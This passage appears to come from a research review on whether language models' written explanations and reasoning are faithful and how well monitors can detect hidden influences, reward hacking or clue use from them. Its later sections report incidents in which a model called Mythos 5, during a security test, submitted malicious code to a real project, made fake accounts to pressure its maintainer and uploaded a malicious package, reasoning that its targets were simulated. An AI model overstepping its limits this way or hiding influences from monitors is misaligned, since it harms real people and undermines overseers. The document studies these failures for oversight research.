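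Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to call pork belly hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The study measures how often such expectations are correct:

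precision = correct expectations / all changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Crowd workers judged what the explanations implied on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. For a second task, predicting which of two replies people prefer, GPT-4 made these judgments instead. Precision on the yes-or-no questions was 77% to 84%. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A reader who simply answered each question correctly might also have matched the models often, since the models were right about 76% of the time.

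Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02). As with the students' ratings, explanations that people found convincing weren't noticeably more likely to lead to correct predictions. Inconsistent ratings alone can't explain this result, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38.

### Gains with models as observers

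Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in a larger study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make and explain binary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave a company. Most of the cases came from public datasets about real people, and one dataset contained dilemmas for self-driving cars. They paired each case with another that differed in at most two features, giving 7,000 pairs. Using existing cases avoided unnatural combinations of features, such as a patient whose details are medically inconsistent.

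The observers in this study were five other language models, and no people took part. Each observer predicted the decision on the second case, once without the explanation of the first decision and once with it. The measure of success was

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The explanations raised observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains were 11.0% to 36.5%.

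Perfect prediction is impossible when a model answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation limits the possible gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall from perfect prediction had a cause other than this variation.

The average gain also varied widely by topic, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong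 prediction.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if it does not reflect how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Model family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Share of gain that remained |
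|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude from the differences that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The differences are consistent, but about nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on such knowledge, and the rest may have another explanation. A model that strongly associates chest pain with heart disease may rely on chest pain in its diagnoses and also mention it when asked for reasons. Its explanation would then help predict its decisions without describing how it made any of them.

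The borrowed explanations were also a weak comparison, because each came from a model explaining its own answer. A stricter test would show an outside model many of the first model's decisions and ask it to explain them.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern. The main observer was GPT-5-mini, which predicted how three small models would answer a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Seeing which sentence of the passage an attribution method had identified as most influential raised it by 10 to 17 points, but seeing the most influential words hardly helped. Short justifications that the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

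Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the observer predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other models' answers. The reasoning may help with other models because some of it describes the passage rather than anything specific to Llama. In one example, the changed question was about when an office was founded, and Llama's reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions that office, which helps predict any competent model's answer.

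### Gains with people as observers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to changed questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is so small that it could easily be chance, so the clearer effect of the explanations was to make people more certain.

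The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. They predicted best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. In other cases, a convincing detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One volunteer reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police work dangerous.

Model observers in the same study gained 15 to 32 points on average. These gains are not comparable with people's, because the model observers could apparently decline to guess, while people had to answer every question. On the questions that both attempted, the model observer and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

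Chen and colleagues had found a closer match between GPT-4 and people, with a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.50 between people. But their task was to decide what an explanation logically implied, which is narrower than predicting what a model will do. Model observers can also be biased. Urban (2026), in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, asked a small model to pick out another model's summary from five. It chose Llama 3's summary, which was not the target, more than 80% of the time, whether or not it saw which parts of the article had influenced the target.

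The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to people such as claims officers. Hong and Roth's volunteers read explanations from an older model about a different kind of question, so their small gain doesn't show whether Mayne's gains would carry over. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same 7,000 pairs, or a sample of them.

### How well people know their own reasons

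Judging a model's reasons against human ones assumes that people know what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, summarise this as the view that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterwards.

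Some of the evidence comes from choice blindness experiments, in which experimenters secretly alter the outcome of a person's choice, then ask for the reasons behind it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites the finding that people can give convincing reasons even for these altered outcomes. This human form of post-rationalization shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but the experiments don't measure how often they do so when nobody has interfered with their choice.

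Another method compares the weights that people say they gave to different factors with the weights that their decisions reveal. In the simplest model of such decisions,

value of an option = Σ wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the option's score on factor j and wⱼ is the weight the person gives that factor. A researcher estimates the weights from many choices and compares them with the person's own account. Morris and colleagues report that earlier work of this kind gave mixed results. They criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up all the factors in this way. In their own data only 40% of people did, while the rest used shortcuts such as considering a single factor. Fitting the wrong model can make people seem less aware of their reasons than they are.

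Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine factors, and then reported how much each factor had mattered. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single factor, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance.

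These people might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the people's own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to have known something their choices didn't reveal. This is a harder test than borrowing another model's explanation, because the observers saw every choice and tried to explain the choices of that particular person.

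The results don't refute Nisbett and Wilson in general. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the factors were listed for them, so the study couldn't reveal the influence of anything not on the list. The participants were also choosing what they liked, while professional assessors judge evidence by a standard someone else set.

### Why a human rationale is an imperfect record

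Annotators who highlight words have usually received a different instruction from Morris and colleagues' participants. They are asked to mark words that justify a label, which need not be the words that led them to it. An annotator may decide from an overall impression and then look for a phrase that supports the decision, or she may be justifying a label that someone else chose.

Experimenters also can't check her highlights as easily as a model's. They can run a model on a file, delete a letter and run it again with no memory of the first run, but a person who has read the letter can't forget it. To test people, experimenters have to use many similar cases, as Morris and colleagues did, or give different versions to different people.

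An insurer could give two similar groups of claims officers the same file, with a different postcode for each group. If one group refused the claim clearly more often, the postcode would have influenced some officers, even if every officer cited the clause that excludes slow leaks. Without that test, we can't tell whether a model that relies on the postcode differs from the officers in what affects the decision, or only in the reasons given for it.

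## Testing whether monitors can catch problems by reading a model's reasoning

A monitor that looks for a specified problem needs less from a model's reasoning than someone who wants to understand how the model reached its answer. The reasoning can leave out some of what produced the answer, as long as it reveals the problem. If the insurer's model writes that it is refusing a claim because of the postcode, a monitor can report this even if the rest of the reasoning is wrong. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the material it receives.

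### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The main argument for monitoring written reasoning comes from the design of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token at a time, and for each token, information passes through a fixed series of layers in one direction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. To complete a task with a long enough series of dependent steps, the model therefore has to write down some of its intermediate results, as a person does when multiplying large numbers on paper.

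Models also learn from human writing, so by default people can understand these intermediate results. If serious misbehaviour such as sabotage takes careful planning, some of the plan should appear in the text. Models may also reason in writing when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Because training could change this tendency, they consider it less dependable than a need to reason in writing.

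They also acknowledge gaps in the argument. The text must contain some of the model's reasoning, but maybe not the part a monitor needs. Some harmful actions may take little reasoning. Future models may also be able to reason at length in their activations, which is why *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes letting qualified outsiders check whether a model still needs written reasoning.

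Emmons and colleagues developed the argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They argued that earlier failures came from tasks that models could do without written reasoning, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). On such tasks, the text may only justify an answer the model has already reached. When Emmons and colleagues used tasks that required written reasoning, monitoring was perfect or close to it.

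### Detecting a clue that the model doesn't admit using

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) also examines whether reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Multiple-choice questions would have been easier to get right by luck. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 such questions without clues, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

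The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to calculations and puzzles. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately.

METR's researchers used two definitions of faithfulness. In their example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict definition because the model doesn't admit using the clue, but it meets the relaxed one, which requires the text to either show every major step or mention the clue. The models often failed the strict test, even with complex clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, the researchers found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

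OpenAI's o3 then acted as the monitor, reading each problem, the model's reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, to decide whether the model had used one. On prompts that the researchers had not used to develop the monitor, it flagged 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue (its sensitivity) and correctly left 96.2% of the other cases unflagged (its specificity). Sensitivity was still 99% for clues that the models could understand without written reasoning, even though their reasoning was often unfaithful in those cases.

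This is strong evidence that a monitor can detect clue use that the model doesn't report. However, the innocent cases used easier problems and different prompts, so the monitor may have relied partly on those differences. The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

A human reviewer would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves a real problem. Out of 100,000 cases, a monitor with these rates would flag about 99 of the 100 real problems and about 3,800 cases with no problem, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct.

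METR does not expect monitoring to work this well for simple influences, such as a protected characteristic that a model takes into account when reviewing a CV. The postcode in the insurer example is also a simple influence.

### The case against relying on written reasoning

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A transformer does many calculations in parallel, while a text presents steps one at a time, so the text can describe only part of what happened. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

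A model can also make a mistake in its text and then continue as if it hadn't. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the model calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would reach a different answer than the model did.

Some of their evidence is weaker. They describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after an experimenter deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and conclude that it had not relied on that step. But they also suggest that models have several ways to reach such answers, so the model may have relied on the step until it was deleted and then reached the answer another way.

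A monitor looking for fraud doesn't need to know how the model adds, so many of these gaps don't matter. A gap does matter when the written reasoning leaves out the problem the monitor is looking for. Barez and colleagues accept that unfaithful reasoning can be useful, but warn that it may hide systematic biases and lead people to trust a model too much when the stakes are high. Of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers they surveyed, 244 treated chain of thought as a way to interpret models. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. Barez and colleagues recommend using interventions to check written reasoning before relying on it as an explanation.

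Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), reply that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. For some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't help a monitor if the reasoning omits what the monitor has to detect.

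### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

If Emmons and colleagues are right, such omissions should largely disappear when a model can't reach the answer without written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3 8B to diagnose patients with one of ten thyroid conditions. They sampled many answers with and without a detail such as the patient's sex, then calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced:

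R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail in the record, and p₀ is the share without it. If these are 50% and 40%, R is 20%, so the detail influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, although the experiment can't show which ones. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning uses the detail, divided by R and capped at 1. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in 5% of correct answers, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

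They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. In a second task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the reasoning also often left out the influence of age and sex.

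A human reader would probably have missed these influences too. The researchers read samples from the failures and agreed every time with the labels a judge model had given the reasoning. Models often listed all of a patient's details at the start and then didn't use them in the rest of the text, so a mention alone is weak evidence that a detail affected the answer.

Bürger and colleagues explain that reasoning can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the property a monitor is looking for. For example, a model might need to write out conversions of laboratory results but consider the patient's age in a single step at the end. To test this, they kept the earlier reasoning fixed and inserted the missing detail at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence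 came through the reasoning, even though the text didn't reveal it.

They suggest that monitoring may become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the property itself. Their experiments don't test this and cover only harmless influences on models with up to 31 billion parameters.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports a similar problem in seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model chose between two flights after the user mentioned in passing that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and was told which remark to look for.

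When the prompt told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the resulting changes in behaviour, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. When the prompt contained only a casual remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth.

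Monitors caught more of the changes in everyday choices when the influence depended on written reasoning, with detection rising from 12% to 51%. The experimenters replaced the remark with a chain of facts that the model had to connect. One chain led from the airline to the company that operated it, then to a ground-handling contractor that had been fined for withholding overtime pay. In the same kind of task, ordinary instructions to focus on practical factors reduced detection of casual remarks from 16% to 5%, although the remarks still changed the models' choices.

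The monitor had only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so the full text might have revealed more. But it had an advantage over most human readers because it was checking for a specific influence. A claims officer, for example, may never think to check whether the postcode mattered.

### Measuring monitorability across many tests

Detection varies too much between tasks for any one test to settle how monitorable a model is. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore assembled a large set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes, the tests are of three kinds:

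- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests ask whether the reasoning shows the steps needed to solve a task.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the reasoning predicts a property of the final response, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula for their main metric:

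g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Because the two rates are multiplied, a monitor can't score well just by flagging everything, which would give 1 × 0 = 0. Flagging a random half of cases gives 0.25. METR's monitor would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. Guan, Wang and colleagues calculate the same minimum share as Bürger and colleagues and expect the monitor to flag at least that share of answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that the target is an outcome that would not have occurred without the intervention, so a hint that changed only the reasoning would not count.

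Duzan and Stickland report that the overall score in *Monitoring Monitorability* was roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A monitor would score 0.76 if its sensitivity and specificity were both 87%. On Duzan and Stickland's own four tasks with casual influences, the scores on the same metric were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, so monitors can have a good average score and still usually miss some types of influence.

A good score also doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because a monitor might do just as well by watching the model's actions alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in which access to the reasoning substantially improved monitoring. Duzan and Stickland describe an earlier study of reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored. In that study, monitors that read the reasoning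 detected reward hacking better than those that saw only actions.

Guan, Wang and colleagues also found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, according to Duzan and Stickland. But in one earlier hint test, reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Training a model to reason more briefly can remove information that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B this way, then had a judge model score its reasoning from 0 to 4 on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether an unaided person could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The combined score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training, which rewarded reasoning that made the model's output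 easier to predict, recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

### Missing information and mistakes by the monitor

Reasoning can lose coverage while remaining easy to read. In the earlier study *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems whose scoring wrongly accepted any negative number. The model learned to write sensible steps and then give a negative answer. Its reasoning scored 3.97 for legibility but 2.13 for coverage, so a person would find it clear but not learn how the model had chosen its answer. Training had rewarded only the answer, so the model had no direct incentive to hide anything from a monitor.

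Anwar and colleagues also derived a limit on how much reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor has to detect, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Let δ be the gain in an ideal monitor's accuracy when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0, no monitor can benefit from the reasoning. If it is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

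Reasoning can reveal a lot about an output without revealing the property of interest:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is all the information that the reasoning gives about the output. The last term is the part about other features of the output. For example, a model's reasoning might show which sorting method its code will use, but not whether the code will cheat. Necessary reasoning always gives some information about the output, but that information may all be about these other features.

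Real monitors also make mistakes that an ideal monitor would not. Anwar and colleagues limit the resulting loss of accuracy by adding two sources of error:

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. Despite its name, it doesn't mean that the reasoning lacks information, which would limit even an ideal monitor. Elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it knew the output. For example, a programmer makes this error if they predict exactly what code a model will write but don't recognise a security flaw in it.

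How to improve oversight depends on why monitoring fails. If the reasoning lacks the information, reading it more carefully won't help, and someone has to test the model in another way or train it to write more informative reasoning. If the monitor misunderstands the reasoning, it needs to know the model better. In theory, using a copy of the model as the monitor removes this information gap completely. Reducing elicitation error takes more expertise or time. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

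Their analysis covers properties of the output, such as cheating in code. It may not extend to how the model reached the output, so it doesn't directly cover whether a postcode influenced a refusal.

### A jury that had the reference answers

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that people often treat as one.

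| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | The text is available |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Tests of the model's activations |
| Mechanistic localizability | Does a small part of the network control the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
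| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the problem? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |

In the first case study, the experimenters had a small open model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code. They identified a pattern in its activations associated with finding a flaw, then suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is only weak evidence that the written analysis reflected the computation, because the result was borderline (p = 0.051) and only 36 of the 59 cases had verdicts that the experimenters could compare.

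A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so it had far more information than an ordinary monitor. Its grades matched a human reviewer's 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. A second human expert, who saw the same material as the jury, agreed moderately with the first reviewer (kappa 0.56), but the jury's kappa with either person was only about 0.15.

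In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but both human reviewers rejected it. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory. The jury could have found this flaw in the argument as written, and more faithful reasoning would not have helped them find it.

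Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that monitors got wrong, so the 42% is not a typical accuracy for monitors. The figure also depends on the distinction between partially correct and incorrect analyses. By the published counts, a human who reviewed everything the jury didn't grade as correct would see 25 of the 28 flawed analyses and 17 of the 31 sound ones. The jury's g-mean² would then be 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.40, while a monitor that graded everything as correct would catch no flaws and score 0. A jury that combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did somewhat better at separating correct analyses from the rest, though not all of its members voted in every case.

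This result supports using reviewers who know the subject for human oversight. Two people with relevant expertise agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them. But they still disagreed often (kappa = 0.56), so one expert's verdict isn't fully reliable either.

### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

In the second case study, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B exam questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor supported a wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the statement but switched to the professor's answer when the statement was included. One of these questions asked what Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem illustrated, and the model switched from religious pilgrimage to the reconstruction of trade routes.

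GPT-5.4 monitored 11 cases in which the model had switched and 11 in which it hadn't. It saw the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and it classified all 22 cases correctly. But the final answer was wrong in every switched case and right in all the others, so a rule that checked only whether the final answer was correct also got all 22 right. The test therefore doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

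The monitor's success also did not show how the professor's opinion had affected the model. Li and colleagues tried seven activation-patching tests and did not find a small part of the network that controlled the effect. The effect may be spread across the network, or the tests may have missed the part that controls it, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. They propose that researchers making claims about oversight say which links between the model's computation, its reasoning, its output and the monitor they have tested and which they have assumed.

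A person with the correct answers could have done the monitor's job without reading any reasoning. People seldom have those answers in ordinary use, so a perfect score in this test doesn't show that they could recognise a swayed answer. To find out whether the model's reasoning helps its claims officers, the insurer could plant errors in some files, then have one group review the files with the reasoning and another without it.

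## Human-readable reasons in the oversight of deployed systems

Researchers who test a monitor decide what it can read, but once a system is deployed, the developer usually decides. Most people then see only a final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

### What developers publish about reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, mainly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The audit covers five items:

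- whether qualified outsiders can get the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- how faithful the reasoning is
- how much harmful behaviour the developer's monitors miss
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

All three developers fully report the last item and partly report the other four. The paper concludes that developers could report the full set, because at least one of them has reported each item. That conclusion is optimistic, since nobody has yet fully reported the other four.

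Faithfulness is especially hard to compare. Anthropic's system cards include a score for unfaithful reasoning from an automated audit. The audit finds some unfaithful reasoning in every model, but less in more powerful ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports, though it has published separate research on it. The paper recommends several tests because each detects a different failure. A hint test can reveal post-rationalization but not a message hidden in the choice of words. Testers can look for hidden messages by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model does worse at its task.

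Developers' results suggest monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and found that the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. This weakens the main argument for monitoring, which applies to tasks a model can't do without writing. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still judged the reasoning legible and informative. OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease in monitorability, so publishing a poor score doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it.

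Ordinary users generally see a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold the full text, because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The outside evaluator METR has read raw reasoning from developers' internal models under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning for specific safety checks. But outsiders can't count on this access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept one new Claude model out of the British government's pre-release tests.

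### An attack on a target the model called simulated

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had full access to the models' reasoning when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

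In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. eWeek reports that a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers, so the first warning came from the models' actions rather than their reasoning.

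Published safety ratings had also provided little warning. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of Mythos 5's system card, changing the alignment risk (the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low".

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the people were real. In August, UK AISI was still unsure how much the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

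### Replaying the attack with different facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated realistic responses to its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

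After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it continued the task, it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the experimenters also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

The instruction not to attack changed the model's behaviour and the evidence that the maintainer was real did not, so under the causal definition the model used only the instruction. Someone reading the transcript couldn't have discovered this, because it shows what the model did with only one set of facts. As in the earlier experiments with track records, the model could answer correctly when asked but didn't act on the answer.

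The replays don't fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked. Its reasoning sometimes returned to the claim that the maintainer was simulated, despite the clarifications. When the experimenters asked about the maintainer after every turn, it said the maintainer was simulated more often as the task went on. The claim may have influenced the attack even though evidence against the claim had no effect. Before every replay, the experimenters replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", so the replays can't show how much those words contributed to the original attack.

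They added the clarifications in random batches rather than one at a time, so if attacks had become rarer, they would have needed more runs to find out which clarification was responsible. This matters less because attacks didn't become rarer, though 25 attacks in 25 replays are still compatible with a true rate of about 89%.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question, since the experimenters found a clear gap in only three models when they asked just whether the maintainer was real.

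Järviniemi and colleagues attribute Mythos 5's behaviour to "motivated reasoning", which favours whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. For example, the model argued that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, so honest mistakes would also tend to support that conclusion, which makes the pattern weaker evidence of a motive than it seems.

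### When reading the reasoning misled the developer

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other incidents includes a stronger test of motivated reasoning. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from a real system. Seeing the evidence during the task therefore seems to have changed how the model interpreted it.

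In its first report on these incidents, in July, Anthropic suggested, based on its models' reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had rerun the models from various points in three of the incidents, sometimes with edited evidence.

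| Model | Impression from the transcript | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It attacked because it thought the internet was simulated | Clearer evidence that the internet was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It stopped once it realised that its target was real | It continued the attack in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | It attacked significantly less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |

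Rerunning a test is useful even when the tester changes nothing, because a single outcome may be due to chance. For example, the internal research model appears in its transcript to stop when it learns the truth, but it might not stop on another run.

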